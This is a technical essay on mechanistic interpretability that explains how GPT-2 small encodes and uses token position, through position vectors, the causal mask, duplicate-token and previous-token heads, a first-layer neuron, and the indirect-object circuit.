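*Understanding positional features in layer 0 SAEs* applied a sparse autoencoder to the input of GPT-2 small's first layer. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to describe each vector with a few features from a large set. About 50 of its roughly 24,000 features responded to position, most of them to a range of positions. The autoencoder was trained only on texts of up to 128 tokens. Neighbouring position vectors have very high cosine similarity, so a separate feature for every position would add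 little. The ranges are therefore partly a product of the autoencoder. Unlike the neurons, its features also aren't parts of GPT-2 that later layers could use.

### What GPT-2's heads do with these vectors

A regular curve makes pointer arithmetic possible, but each head still needs weights that use it. With M again as the query-key matrix, a first-layer head's score, leaving out the biases and normalisation, is

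(t_i + p_i)ᵀ M (t_j + p_j) = t_iᵀ M t_j + t_iᵀ M p_j + p_iᵀ M t_j + p_iᵀ M p_j.

Only the last term compares one position with another. *Deconstructing Positional Information* (2025) notes that in models with learned position vectors, any pattern that depends only on the offset must come from this term.

In *The Case for Translation-Invariant Self-Attention in Transformer-Based Language Models*, Wennberg and Henter (2021) tested for such a pattern in ALBERT, a compact model that reads text in both directions. They replaced every token embedding with the average one, so that only the positions differed. In all 12 heads of the first layer, the attention scores depended mostly on the offset, and in some heads they peaked at short distances. The dot products between the position vectors showed the same regularity, which increased with longer training. This is good evidence that the heads' weights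 preserve the regularity of the vectors. Unlike ALBERT, GPT-2 has a causal mask, so it could achieve some of the same behaviour by other means.

Some of the clearest evidence for GPT-2 comes from *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026), which measured how a head's output varies between occurrences of the same token. It identifies five positional heads in layers 1 and 2 (counting from 0) and describes them as writing the current token's position into the residual stream. A pointer to an earlier copy would instead have to contain that copy's position. The paper also notes that position can be easy to decode from a head's output while accounting for little of its variance. Training a decoder to read position from a head's output would therefore overstate how much of that output concerns position.

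An experiment on another helix gives a further reason for caution. Some models count the characters in a line, which helps them predict where it will break, and represent this count along a helix. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) fine-tuned such a model to bring the curve closer to an ideal helix, then patched the resulting curve into the original model. The line-break error fell only from 13.5 to 12.9, so making the helix more regular did little by itself, though the original model may still use it.

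GPT-2's most precise previous-token head, L4H11 (head 11 in layer 4), gets its precision mainly from signals that earlier layers compute, not directly from the position vectors. It is still unknown whether any induction head uses the helix. An experimenter could test this by rotating only the helical part of the copied position vector, by the angle that corresponds to ten tokens, instead of replacing the whole vector. If the head's attention moves about ten tokens forward, the head uses the helix to determine where to attend. If its attention moves only when the smaller components are shifted as well, the head uses the position information in those components.

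## How later layers recover position from the causal mask

A transformer can infer a token's position without a position vector. The causal mask lets the first token attend to one token, the second to two and the tenth to ten. A head has no direct access to this count, but the count affects any average it takes over the tokens it can see.

### Counting tokens with an average

*The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple construction for a model with no position encoding. With tokens numbered from 1, the t-th token can attend to t tokens. The construction assumes that the first token of every text has a marker, an entry that is 1 in its vector and 0 in every other token's vector.

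1. A first-layer head gives every token the same key, so every attention score equals the same number s.
2. The softmax turns equal scores into equal weights: A_tj = exp(s) / (t · exp(s)) = 1/t.
3. The head's values keep only the marker, so the first token has the value 1 and every other token has 0.
4. The weighted sum at token t is (1/t) · 1 + (1/t) · 0 + … = 1/t.
5. The head writes 1/t into an unused entry of the residual stream, and the next MLP layer can convert it into t.

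If "When" carries the marker in the example sentence, the first "John" is the fourth token and receives 0.25, and the second is the tenth and receives 0.10.

The signal fades quickly as position increases. The tenth and eleventh tokens receive 0.100 and 0.091, which are easy to tell apart, but the values for the 1,000th and 1,001st differ by about one millionth. In general, the values at positions t and t + 1 differ by 1/(t(t + 1)). If other activity in the model shifts the signal by 0.0001, the estimated position is off by 0.01 tokens at the tenth token, by one token at the 100th and by about 100 tokens at the 1,000th.

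Once the residual stream contains t, a later head can compare positions. Kazemnejad and colleagues give the head a query containing (1, −t) and keys containing (j, 1), so that the score includes j − t. This favours recent tokens, but it can't pick out a token six places back, for the same reason that position vectors on a straight line can't. If an MLP wrote the sine and cosine of t instead, the head could use the rotations described for GPT-2's position vectors. The proof by Kazemnejad and colleagues shows that suitable weights exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them.

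### Averages without a marker

A head can also produce a position signal by averaging ordinary tokens. Suppose it averages t unrelated vectors of length 1, which are nearly perpendicular in many dimensions. Each contributes 1/t² to the squared length of the average, so the total is about 1/t. *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models* (Chi, Fan and colleagues, 2023) derives the same 1/t decline for a GPT-style model with random weights. Chi, Fan and colleagues also trained a small classifier, or probe, to predict position from the output of an untrained model that received random vectors. The probe recovered position, and did better when the model had more layers.

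The derivation assumes that all the tokens differ, so repeated tokens introduce an error. At the second "John", the average covers ten tokens, and two of them are "John". Its squared length is (8 × 1² + 2²) / 10² = 0.12 instead of 0.10. If all the tokens differed, 0.12 would correspond to a position between the eighth and ninth. The repetition therefore distorts the model's estimate of the token's position. A head that reads only the marker avoids this error.

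The direction of the average also changes with position. Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025) found in *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* that neighbouring positions have similar vectors because their averages share most of the same tokens. If the token vectors are perpendicular and equal in length, the cosine between the averages at token m and a later token n is √(m/n). This is 0.71 for tokens 10 and 20 but 0.995 for tokens 1,000 and 1,010, so a gap of ten tokens is obvious near the start of a text and hard to detect later.

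In one task that closely resembles pointing at a repeat, Zuo and colleagues trained a six-layer model with no position encoding. The model is given up to nine digits followed by a target digit, and must output the position of the target's first occurrence. It reached more than 90% accuracy. Zuo and colleagues then measured how often, for a given token, the nearer of two earlier tokens had the more similar vector. The rate was 55% at the input, close to chance. It rose to 96% after the second and third layers and fell to 79% after the fifth.

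Zuo and colleagues argue that vector length alone is a poorer guide to position than similarity, and on a task about reordered digits it was much worse in the last layer. But on the first-occurrence task, length gave the right order slightly more often than similarity in most layers. They also concede that neither signal is accurate enough to explain how well their models perform.

### Language models without position encoding

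These signals are good enough for ordinary language modelling. In *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022) trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters with and without position encoding. On a large collection of English text, the largest model had a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 13.10 without position encoding and 13.05 with learned position vectors. In a model that fills in missing words and has no causal mask, leaving out position vectors raised perplexity from 4.06 to 147.18.

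Haviv and colleagues also trained probes to read each token's position from every layer. In the model without position encoding, the probes did no better than chance at the first layer, but they could read position within four layers. By the middle of the network, they did about as well as on the model with learned vectors. Their predictions became less precise later in the text, which Chi and colleagues attribute to the 1/t curve flattening out.

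A probe can find information that the model never uses. Haviv and colleagues therefore shuffled the tokens before a chosen word, and the average error in predicting that word rose from about 4 to about 11. This shows that the model depends on word order, but not that it depends on position numbers, because shuffling would also disrupt content tags.

Kazemnejad and colleagues compared attention patterns instead. They found that the patterns in models without position encoding were most like those in T5 and least like those in models with absolute or rotary encoding. T5 adds a learned amount to each attention score depending on the distance between the two tokens. This is some evidence that training favours relative position, but the comparison uses only the most similar pair of heads in each layer, so one distance-sensitive head could produce the result.

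*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) argues that the 1/t signal is weaker than the position information from vectors added at the input. It also points out that in Kazemnejad and colleagues' results, neither kind of model could copy random word sequences twice as long as those it had trained on.

*A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer* (Heimersheim and Janiak, 2023) describes a circuit in which some heads appear to get position from the causal mask. The model completes a function's documentation, which lists the arguments in the same order as the function's definition. After repeating one name, the model has to find the next one in the definition. The circuit is a useful example from a trained model, though a four-layer model without MLPs may have fewer ways of computing position than GPT-2. Some recent rotary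 models don't apply rotary embeddings in a few layers, where the mask could matter again.

### How L4H11 finds the previous token

GPT-2 has position vectors, so in principle it doesn't need to recover position from the causal mask. Yedidia tested whether GPT-2 small relies on those vectors to find the previous token, focusing on L4H11, the model's most precise previous-token head.

He first replaced the position vectors with averages over groups of ten, so that ten tokens in a row shared one vector. A head that found its target by matching exact position vectors could no longer tell those ten apart. But L4H11's attention pattern hardly changed, and the model could still repeat a pair of words in the right order with more than 99% confidence. Its performance began to break down only when the groups reached 50 or 100 positions.

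He then restored the vectors and, in the first four layers, stopped every fifth token from attending to the token before it. This disrupted L4H11's pattern, so the head needs information that earlier heads collect from the previous token. Blocking that attention removes everything those heads would have collected, including the previous token's identity, so this experiment alone can't show that the missing information was about position.

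Yedidia proposes that early heads restore the missing order by attending roughly evenly to earlier tokens. For example, suppose position were a single number, and each position's number were replaced by the average of its block of ten. Positions 0 to 9 would all have the value 4.5 and positions 10 to 19 the value 14.5, so positions 12 and 13 would look identical. A head that averages the values up to and including the current token gets 88.5/13 ≈ 6.8 at position 12 and 103/14 ≈ 7.4 at position 13, because the mask lets position 13 include one more token.

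He looked for the resulting signal by giving GPT-2 a single token repeated 1,024 times and subtracting the average vector. In layer 2 (counting from 0), the resulting vectors formed a different helix from the original position vectors. A text of identical tokens can't show the extra position information that comes from averaging different words, so this measurement may miss part of the signal.

Earlier previous-token heads, such as L2H2 and L3H3, use this signal in an indirect way:

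1. Near the current token, the attention score rises with position, so later tokens score higher.
2. The mask removes all tokens after the current one, which leaves the current token with the highest score.
3. The head lowers the score of any token that matches the current one, including the current token itself.
4. The previous token now has the highest score.

Suppose the score rises by 1 per token and a match lowers it by 3. At position 9 of the example sentence, position 8 scores 8, position 7 scores 7 and position 9 scores 9 − 3 = 6. The comma at position 8 gets about 0.58 of the attention. If position 8 also contained "John", its score would fall to 5, and the head would attend most to position 7.

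L4H11 is much more selective. On average, its second most attended offset gets only 1% as much attention as the previous token, compared with 33% for L2H2 and L3H3. Yedidia describes it as combining the outputs of at least six earlier heads. To test this, he again averaged the position signal in groups of ten, this time immediately before each head's layer. The averaging badly damaged L2H2's pattern but had little effect on L4H11's, as we would expect if L4H11 relies mainly on the earlier heads' outputs.

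L4H11 also has trouble when two identical tokens are adjacent, probably because it inherits the mistake from the earlier heads, which lower the previous token's score when it matches the current one. This could cause errors in an induction head that uses key composition. In "John John went", for example, the second "John" may receive a tag for the word before the pair.

Duplicate-token heads can't rule out their own position in this way, because they have to score matching tokens higher. They need positional information to distinguish the two copies, which is hardest when the copies are adjacent.

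Yedidia also tested whether L4H11 affects copying. GPT-2 had to repeat "ninja turtle pirate", and after "ninja" it predicted "turtle" with 99% probability. He changed L4H11's attention so that "pirate" received the information that "ninja" came before it, and doubled the head's output. The model then predicted "pirate" with 65% probability and "turtle" with 26%. This supports key composition in GPT-2, since changing the tag on "pirate" changed which word the model copied. Without the doubling, the change had little effect, perhaps because later heads also read the tags written by the other previous-token heads.

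### Position patterns in later layers

Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, separates the effects of position and content on attention. If a key is the sum of a position part P_j and a content part E_j, then

exp(q · k_j / √d) = exp(q · P_j / √d) × exp(q · E_j / √d).

Gibson calls the softmax of the position part alone the positional kernel. It is roughly the attention pattern the head would have if every token were the same. For the six heads he studied most closely in GPT-2 small's first layer, this approximation typically misplaced only about 5% of the attention. First-layer kernels either concentrate on nearby tokens, decline slowly with distance, or stay almost uniform.

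The six heads have slowly declining kernels and average over the surrounding text, which makes them plausible sources for the signal Yedidia describes. Suppose each token's weight in such an average is 0.98 times that of the token after it. For unrelated tokens, the cosine between the averages at tokens 10 and 20 is 0.63, because so few tokens come before them. After the first hundred or so tokens, the cosine settles close to 0.98 to the power of the distance, which is 0.82 for a gap of ten, whether the pair is 200 or 900 tokens in. From then on, unlike uniform averages, these averages no longer indicate absolute position, but they encode nearby distances equally well throughout the rest of the text.

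GPT-2 needs only approximate position vectors to produce such a gradual decline. Consistent with this, Yedidia's plots show that averaging the vectors in groups of ten changed little for most first-layer heads. The two clear exceptions, L0H4 and L0H7, are among the three heads that Gibson classifies as local. GPT-2 may therefore use its position vectors for approximate position and the causal mask for exact order.

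For later layers, Gibson's post *positional kernels of attention heads* estimates P_j by averaging the keys at each position over about 500 texts. Local kernels are especially common in the third and fourth layers, which contain L2H2 and L3H3. The kernels of three known induction heads, L5H0, L5H1 and L5H5, are close to uniform.

If induction heads use pointers, the pointer in a query should match the position part of one key, so the kernel for that query should peak at the target. Near-uniform kernels are mild evidence against pointers, but only if the queries came from repeated tokens, where a pointer would be present. Gibson also treats the later kernels as approximations, because he expects later layers to represent positions that depend on the text, such as the number of the current sentence. Averaging over many texts would blur this signal.

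### What the mask can supply for a repeated token

The mask can supply the absolute position of the earlier copy to within one token near the start of a text, but far less precisely after a thousand tokens. The distance between the copies is harder to get from a uniform average. In the example, the model must turn 0.25 and 0.10 back into positions 4 and 10 before subtracting them. If the sentence came after 1,000 other tokens, the model would have to start from 0.000996 and 0.000990. Slowly declining averages work better for short distances, as long as both copies fall within the stretch of text that the head averages over.

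An order label may be easier to compute, because a head can count some tokens and ignore the rest. Suppose it attends equally to the marked first token and to names, and to nothing else. The marker then has weight 1/2 at "Mary", 1/3 at the first "John" and 1/4 at the second. Adding words that aren't names between them doesn't change these weights. There is some evidence that models keep similar counts. *Tiny Mech Interp Projects* describes a probe that reads a word's place in the sequence of words separately from its token position. The probe easily distinguishes the second word from the third but is much less reliable for later words.

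The mask doesn't supply the "John" in a content tag, but it helps previous-token heads write that tag in the right place.

A first-layer duplicate-token head cannot copy any of these mask-based signals from the earlier name, because no earlier head has written one there. Any position it copies must come from the position vector. Duplicate-token heads in later layers could copy either kind of signal.

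## How GPT-2's first layer measures the distance between duplicates

A first-layer head in GPT-2 small copies a position vector from the earlier "John". In two posts on the forum LessWrong, Alex Gibson argues that neurons in the first MLP layer combine this vector with the current token's position and respond to the distance between the two positions. If he is right, the model has already subtracted one position from the other before the second layer begins.

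### Three heads with different reach

The three first-layer heads that attend to copies of the current token are L0H1, L0H5 and L0H10 (0.1, 0.5 and 0.10 in Gibson's notation). He describes their reach as follows:

- L0H1 attends to nearby copies, and its attention declines exponentially as they get further away.
- L0H5 attends roughly equally to all copies, with only a small decline over distance. It behaves differently on some very common tokens, such as the comma, the full stop and "and", which it seems to treat as a group.
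- L0H10 gives only about a quarter of its attention to copies, and it also favours nearby ones.

A head with no preference between the current token and a single earlier copy gives half of its attention to each. Balogh (2026) measured this split in *The Anxiety of Influence*, using 100 sentences that repeat a word such as "doctor". On average, the first occurrence received 0.478 of the attention in L0H1 and 0.452 in L0H5. Unrelated earlier tokens received less than 0.01.

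Balogh also ran the heads on 761 Wikipedia passages of up to 256 tokens. In nearly all of about 36,000 cases, both heads gave the first occurrence at least 0.01 of their attention. This limits how quickly L0H1's attention can decline. If it fell by 5% per token, a copy 100 tokens back would receive about 0.006, and Balogh would have found many cases below 0.01.

L0H10 failed Balogh's test, which requires a head to give the first occurrence at least three times as much attention as unrelated tokens. This is compatible with Gibson's estimate. If the two occurrences in a 12-token sentence split a quarter of the attention equally, the first gets 0.125. The ten other tokens share the remaining 0.75, or 0.075 each, so the ratio is only about 1.7.

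Another forum post, *simply reverse engineering gpt2 small layer 0 part 1*, groups the same three heads based on their weights alone. It adds that L0H10 attends to similar tokens, and from personal pronouns to the people they refer to. Unlike Gibson, it describes L0H5 as favouring a token's first occurrences. It also notes that L0H5 is the only first-layer head in which the current token can change the overall pattern of preferred positions, so each description may be right for some words.

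### What a duplicate-token head writes

Let t be the embedding of the repeated token and p_i the position vector for position i. Gibson uses the approximation for layer normalisation described earlier, with 3.35 as the length of every position vector. The scale factor is then

s(t) = √768 / √(|t|² + 3.35²),

where 768 is the width of the model. All copies of a token share this factor, so the head reads s(t)(t + p_i) from the copy at position i.

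Suppose the copies are at positions i_1 to i_n, the last of which is the current position, and the head gives them attention weights w_1 to w_n that add up to 1. It then collects

s(t)(t + w_1 p_(i_1) + … + w_n p_(i_n))

and passes this through its output-value matrix. The result has a token part, which is the same however often the token has appeared, and a position part, which averages over the copies.

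Wang and colleagues hypothesized that these heads copy the earlier position. This is only partly right for a head that also attends to the current token, because such a head copies a mixture of both positions.

Balogh interprets L0H1 and L0H5 as heads that test whether a token has appeared before, and conjectures that what they copy is secondary. I find this hard to reconcile with Gibson's formula. If a head attends only to copies of the current token, its output for a repeated token differs from its output for a new one only in the position part. Later layers could then detect the repetition from this head's output only by comparing the averaged position with the current one. Balogh studied where the heads attend and did not test this.

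### Reading distance from a falling line

Gibson next looked for neurons that use the position part. GPT-2 small's first MLP layer has 3,072 neurons. For each one, he calculated how much a position vector contributes to its input by way of L0H5:

f(i) = u · W_O W_V p_i,

where u holds the neuron's input weights. He then kept the neurons for which f was large over the whole range of positions. For these neurons, f is close to a straight line that crosses zero near position 500.

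These lines likely come from GPT-2's position vectors. In the reverse-engineering post's plots, some entries of these vectors rise or fall almost linearly with position, while others follow a wave that repeats every 512 tokens. A neuron that reads mainly the near-linear entries receives an input that, plotted against position, is close to a straight line.

Take a neuron whose line falls by 0.01 per token:

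f(i) = 0.01 × (500 − i).

If a word appears at positions 200 and 500, L0H5 at position 500 gives each copy half of its attention. The neuron then receives the average of f(200) = 3 and f(500) = 0, which is 1.5, the value for the midpoint, position 350. If the word had appeared only at position 500, the neuron would have received 0.

This alone does not reveal a repeat, because a word that appears only once, at position 100, also gives the neuron a value of 4. The model also has to cancel the effect of the current position. Gibson's analysis suggests that the rest of the first layer does this. Most of its heads attend to only the last 30 or so tokens, so the position they pass on is close to the current one. L0H11 attends almost uniformly, so it passes on an average that also depends only on the current position. The neuron also receives the current token's position vector directly.

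Call the sum of these other contributions g(m), where m is the current position. The total positional input to the neuron is

w_1 f(i_1) + … + w_n f(i_n) + g(m),

which we can rearrange as

[f(m) + g(m)] + w_1 [f(i_1) − f(m)] + … + w_n [f(i_n) − f(m)].

The first bracket is the input the neuron would receive if the token had no earlier copies. If g rises as fast as f falls, this input stays the same throughout the text. The remaining terms are zero when there is no earlier copy. If the attention weights are equal, these terms are proportional to the average distance back to the copies, counting the current token as a copy 0 tokens away.

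### Neuron 1168

In neuron 1168, the cancellation works well after the first 200 tokens. From there on, the first bracket averages about −0.2. Gibson estimates that copies an average of 100 tokens away add about 1.0. If this average includes the current copy, the slope is 0.01 per token, as in the example above. With those figures, the neuron's positional input would be:

| Current position | Earlier copy | From L0H5 | From everything else | Total |
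|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 | none | 1.5 | −1.7 | −0.2 |
| 500 | none | 0.0 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| 500 | 200 | 1.5 | −0.2 | 1.3 |
| 900 | 600 | −2.5 | 3.8 | 1.3 |

The last two rows have the same total because the earlier copy is 300 tokens back in both, although the tokens are in different parts of the text. An absolute position signal would differ between the two rows.

The neuron responds to an average distance, so it can't identify a particular copy. If the current token counts as distance 0, two earlier copies 150 and 300 tokens back give an average of 150. A single copy 300 tokens back gives the same average, and therefore the same total. The signal also depends on the word, because s(t) is smaller for tokens with longer embeddings. In a later paper, Gibson reports that the combined length of token and position vectors varies by about 20% either way between tokens. At the extremes, the same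 distance could produce a signal 1.5 times as strong for one word as for another.

As a rough check of the neuron's predicted behavior, Gibson used Neuronpedia, a website that collects the texts that activate each neuron most. This neuron's texts mostly contain words that recur occasionally, such as key terms that might appear once a paragraph. He expects the neuron to stay mostly inactive for at least the first 100 tokens, where the positional input is too low.

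Very frequent words don't activate the neuron, which Gibson attributes to their copies being too close together. I don't think this follows if L0H5 attends equally to all copies. Suppose "the" appeared every ten tokens from the start of the text. At position 500, the nearest earlier copy would be 10 tokens back, but the average distance would be 250, which should add 2.5 and activate the neuron strongly.

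Attending slightly more to recent copies would fix this. If each copy's attention declined by 2% per token of distance, the average would fall to about 45 tokens and the added input to 0.45. The small decline that Gibson describes in L0H5 could therefore explain why frequent words don't activate the neuron. Attending more to first occurrences, as in the reverse-engineering post, would make the problem worse. L0H5's unusual treatment of common tokens might also be responsible, or the neuron might respond to the words themselves, which Gibson did not examine. Measuring L0H5's attention from "the" in long texts would help distinguish these explanations.

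Neuron 1168 is unlikely to matter in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The two copies of "John" are 6 tokens apart, so the average distance is 3 and the added input is only 0.03. Gibson thinks L0H1 is more promising here, because it attends to nearby copies and seems to encode their relative position more precisely.

### Pairs of neurons along the position curve

The straight-line entries change in the same direction throughout the text, so one neuron can use them everywhere. The wave-like entries could add information about short distances, but the direction in which they change depends on position. With a wave that repeats every 512 tokens, the curve's direction turns by 0.7° per token. If a neuron measures distance along the curve's direction at position 100, the curve is at right angles to that direction by position 228 and runs in the opposite direction by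 position 356.

The model could get around this by using different neurons for different parts of the curve. Gibson describes such a mechanism in *How transformers can compute distances along a curve locally*, and says GPT-2 appears to use it for duplicate tokens. He explains it with a toy model that receives two nearby positions on a smooth curve, i and j, and has to find i − j:

1. One attention head outputs p_i and another outputs −p_j. Their sum is the difference p_i − p_j, which they write separately from p_i so that the MLP can read both.
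2. The curve has evenly spaced reference points, which Gibson calls sentry points. Near reference point k, the curve is almost straight. Each step of one token adds roughly the same vector, d_k, so p_i − p_j ≈ (i − j) d_k.
3. Each reference point has two neurons, which become active together when p_i is on the stretch of curve around it.
4. The difference p_i − p_j slightly raises the input of one neuron and lowers the input of the other by the same amount.
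5. The MLP's output weights subtract the second neuron's activity from the first's.

One way to write the two neurons is

A_k = max(0, g_k + c z_k)

B_k = max(0, g_k − c z_k),

where z_k = d_k · (p_i − p_j) / |d_k|², which is approximately i − j. The shared input g_k depends on p_i. It is positive on stretch k and negative elsewhere. As long as g_k is larger than the size of c z_k, both neurons are active and

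A_k − B_k = 2c z_k ≈ 2c (i − j).

If g_k is negative enough, both members of the pair are inactive and contribute nothing. Adding up the contributions of all the pairs therefore gives the distance between the two tokens, wherever they are.

Suppose a word appears at positions 197 and 203, with g_k = 3 and c = 0.1. The inputs are 3 + 0.6 and 3 − 0.6, and dividing the difference between the outputs by 2c = 0.2 gives the correct distance, 6. The following table shows what happens when the inputs change:

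| Situation | g_k | A_k | B_k | Distance read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of the stretch | 3.0 | 3.6 | 2.4 | 6 |
| Noise adds 0.5 to both neurons | 3.0 | 4.1 | 2.9 | 6 |
| Noise adds 0.1 to A_k only | 3.0 | 3.7 | 2.4 | 6.5 |
| Near the edge of the stretch | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 4.5 |
| On a different stretch | −2.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0 |

Gibson compares this with twisted-pair cable, in which two wires carry opposite signals and pick up nearly the same interference. The receiver subtracts one signal from the other, which removes the interference and keeps the signal. Similarly, the two neurons can tolerate a lot of shared noise if they respond to it almost identically.

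The fourth row shows one of the limits that Gibson names. Near the edge of a stretch, noise or a weak shared input can turn off one neuron before the other. If the neighbouring pair were in the same state there, it would add another 4.5, bringing the total to 9, which is too high.

The mechanism can also fail if the curve crosses itself, because two distant stretches of it would then activate the same pairs. This matters most if the curve passes through the crossing in different directions, as in a figure of eight. Successive turns of a circle pass through the same points in the same direction, so a pair tuned to one turn would still measure distance correctly on the next.

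A longer text also needs more pairs. At 0.7° per token, a straight-line approximation stays within 5% for about 26 tokens on either side of a reference point. Covering GPT-2's 1,024 positions would take about 20 pairs, or 40 of the first layer's 3,072 neurons. At the same rate, 100,000 positions would take almost 2,000 pairs.

The toy model also assumes that one head outputs the whole of −p_j, whereas L0H1 divides its attention between the earlier copy and the current token. If its attention declined by 2% per token, the earlier copy would get 0.45 of it at a distance of 10, 0.23 at 60 and 0.02 at 200. Even with perfect pairs, the model would then compute these distances as 4.5, 14 and 3.5. The first two are too small but in the right order, so later weights could correct them. The result for 200 is smaller than the result for 10, so L0H1 could support this mechanism only at short range.

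### Evidence that GPT-2 uses the distance

The evidence for neuron 1168 is much stronger than for the paired mechanism. Gibson traced the neuron's positional input through GPT-2's weights and compared the resulting prediction with texts that activate the neuron. For the paired mechanism, he gives a toy construction but doesn't identify the neurons in GPT-2 that would form the pairs or measure how accurately the pairs encode distance.

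Even for neuron 1168, Gibson's analysis is approximate, because it treats the scaling in the MLP's layer normalisation as constant. The scaling depends on the output of all the attention heads, but in practice it stays near 1.2. His later paper tests a similar approximation more thoroughly. For a typical neuron, the input predicted from six first-layer heads had a correlation of 0.95 with the true input over 1,000 texts. This supports the general method, but only one of the three duplicate-token heads, L0H10, is among the six, and Gibson was looking for neurons that respond to subject matter or dialect, not to distance.

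Gibson also points out that a standard mean ablation, which replaces a head's output with its average over other texts, could miss part of the circuit. If those texts keep the current token at the same position, the average still contains the position information that the other heads need to cancel the line. Ablating those heads would then barely change neuron 1168, and the experimenter might conclude that only L0H5, and perhaps L0H1, contributes.

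Balogh's ablations show that the duplicate-token heads contribute to GPT-2's predictions, though not specifically for repeats. Replacing L0H1's output with its average raised perplexity by 3.8% on sentences with a repeated word and by 5.6% on sentences without one. This is consistent with Gibson's formula, in which the head writes the current token's embedding even when the token has no earlier duplicate. Ablating the whole head therefore can't show how much the model depends on the distance between duplicates.

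Gibson says he has not examined whether later layers use these neurons, and no one else appears to have published a test of neuron 1168 or the pairs. The test proposed earlier for induction heads, which changes only the copied position vector, would also work on L0H5. In the example with copies at positions 200 and 500, replacing the vector for 200 with the one for 300 should lower the neuron's input by about 0.5. Passing only that change to later layers would show whether it affects how induction heads or other heads treat the repeated word.

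## The position signal in the indirect object circuit

Wang and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that GPT-2 small passes on the location of a repeated token. When they changed the model's internal signal for that location, the model predicted the wrong name. They traced the signal through the attention heads that complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

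### From the second "John" to the prediction

In the example sentence, the location of the first "John" travels as follows:

1. At S2 (the second "John", position 9), the duplicate-token heads L0H1 and L3H0 attend to S1 (the first "John", position 3). The induction heads L5H5 and L6H9 attend to the token after S1, "went" at position 4. All four heads add their output to the vector at S2.
2. At END (position 13), the heads L7H3, L7H9, L8H6 and L8H10 attend to S2 and copy part of its vector to END. Wang and colleagues call them S-inhibition heads, because they reduce later heads' attention to the subject's name.
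3. Also at END, the name mover heads L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0 use this information in their queries. They attend less to "John" and more to "Mary".
4. The name movers raise the score of the name they attend to, so the model predicts "Mary".

The full circuit has 26 heads. Two of them, the previous-token heads L2H2 and L4H11, write the tags that the induction heads match. Two others lower the score of the name they attend to.

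Wang and colleagues found this route by working backwards from the prediction. They used path patching, which replaces what one head sends directly to chosen later components, while every other head keeps its original output. The replacements came from sentences with the same grammar but no repeated name, such as "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Paul gave a drink to". If replacing a connection lowers the logit difference, the connection carries information that depends on the repetition.

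The name movers put an average of 0.59 of their attention on "Mary". To find out what directs this attention, Wang and colleagues examined the queries. The keys at "Mary" are an unlikely source because the model computes them before it reaches the repeated name. Patching the paths into the queries identified the four S-inhibition heads. Replacing the output of all four together made the name movers attend more to S1 and less to "Mary".

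From END, the S-inhibition heads put an average of 0.51 of their attention on S2. They don't attend to S1 directly, yet their output depends on where S1 is, so they must get its location from information other heads have already written at S2. Patching the paths into their values identified these other heads as the two duplicate-token heads and the two induction heads.

Three less precise heads, L0H10, L5H8 and L5H9, affect the S-inhibition heads' keys instead. Wang and colleagues suggest that these heads amplify the position signal, presumably by drawing more attention to S2. L0H5, the head that supplies neuron 1168 with its distance signal, isn't part of the circuit.

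### Separating the name from its position

The S-inhibition heads could steer the name movers away from S1 in two ways. They could send what Wang and colleagues call a token signal, which carries the name "John" and makes the name movers avoid every "John". Or they could send a position signal, which carries the position of S1 and makes the name movers avoid that position, whatever name is there.

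To separate the two, Wang and colleagues ran the model on altered sentences and patched the output of all four S-inhibition heads into the original. They used three changes, alone or combined:

- replacing both names with random ones, in the same places;
- swapping the two names in the first clause;
- making the other name the subject of the second clause.

The table shows how the resulting six combinations apply to the example sentence. The measured logit differences are averages over many sentences.

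| Source of the patched output | Repeated name | Position of first copy | Logit difference | Simple fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When Mary and John …, John gave … | John | 3 | 3.55 | 3.30 |
| When Anna and Tom …, Tom gave … | Tom | 3 | 2.45 | 2.31 |
| When John and Mary …, Mary gave … | Mary | 3 | 1.77 | 1.32 |
| When John and Mary …, John gave … | John | 1 | −0.99 | −1.32 |
| When Tom and Anna …, Tom gave … | Tom | 1 | −1.96 | −2.31 |
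| When Mary and John …, Mary gave … | Mary | 1 | −3.16 | −3.30 |

In the fourth row, the patched output still comes from a sentence that repeats "John", but the first "John" is now in the position "Mary" has in the original. The logit difference falls from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model prefers "John", the wrong answer. In the third row, where the name is wrong but the position is right, the model still prefers "Mary". Position therefore matters more than the name when the two conflict.

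The second row shows the position signal without a useful token signal. Neither "Anna" nor "Tom" appears in the original sentence, so avoiding "Tom" can't help the model choose between "Mary" and "John". The logit difference is still 2.45, or 69% of the baseline. In the last row, both signals point to the wrong name. The name movers attend to S1 and copy "John", and the result is nearly the reverse of the baseline.

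The last column comes from a formula that adds the two effects:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × token.

The position value is 1 if the position signal matches the original and −1 if it is inverted. The token value is 1 for the original name, 0 for a random name and −1 for the other name in the sentence. Wang and colleagues report a mean error of 7% of the baseline. The two signals act almost independently, since inverting the position signal lowers the logit difference by 4.4 to 4.9 whichever name the patched output contains.

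All six measured values exceed the formula's predictions, by an average of 0.28. Adding this offset as a constant would reduce the mean error to about 3%. The offset may reflect a small preference for the correct name that reaches the model's output without passing through the S-inhibition heads.

### Where the position signal comes from

The S-inhibition heads can get the name "John" from S2 itself, because the vector there starts with the embedding of "John". That vector contains no information about S1 until an attention head adds some.

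Wang and colleagues tested whether the duplicate-token and induction heads supply the position signal. They patched in the output of these heads from sentences in which the repeated name's position had changed. The logit difference fell at least 88% as much as it did when they patched the S-inhibition heads. When they changed the repeated name but kept its position, the fall was less than 8% as large. Nearly all of the position signal therefore passes through these earlier heads, while the token signal mostly comes from elsewhere.

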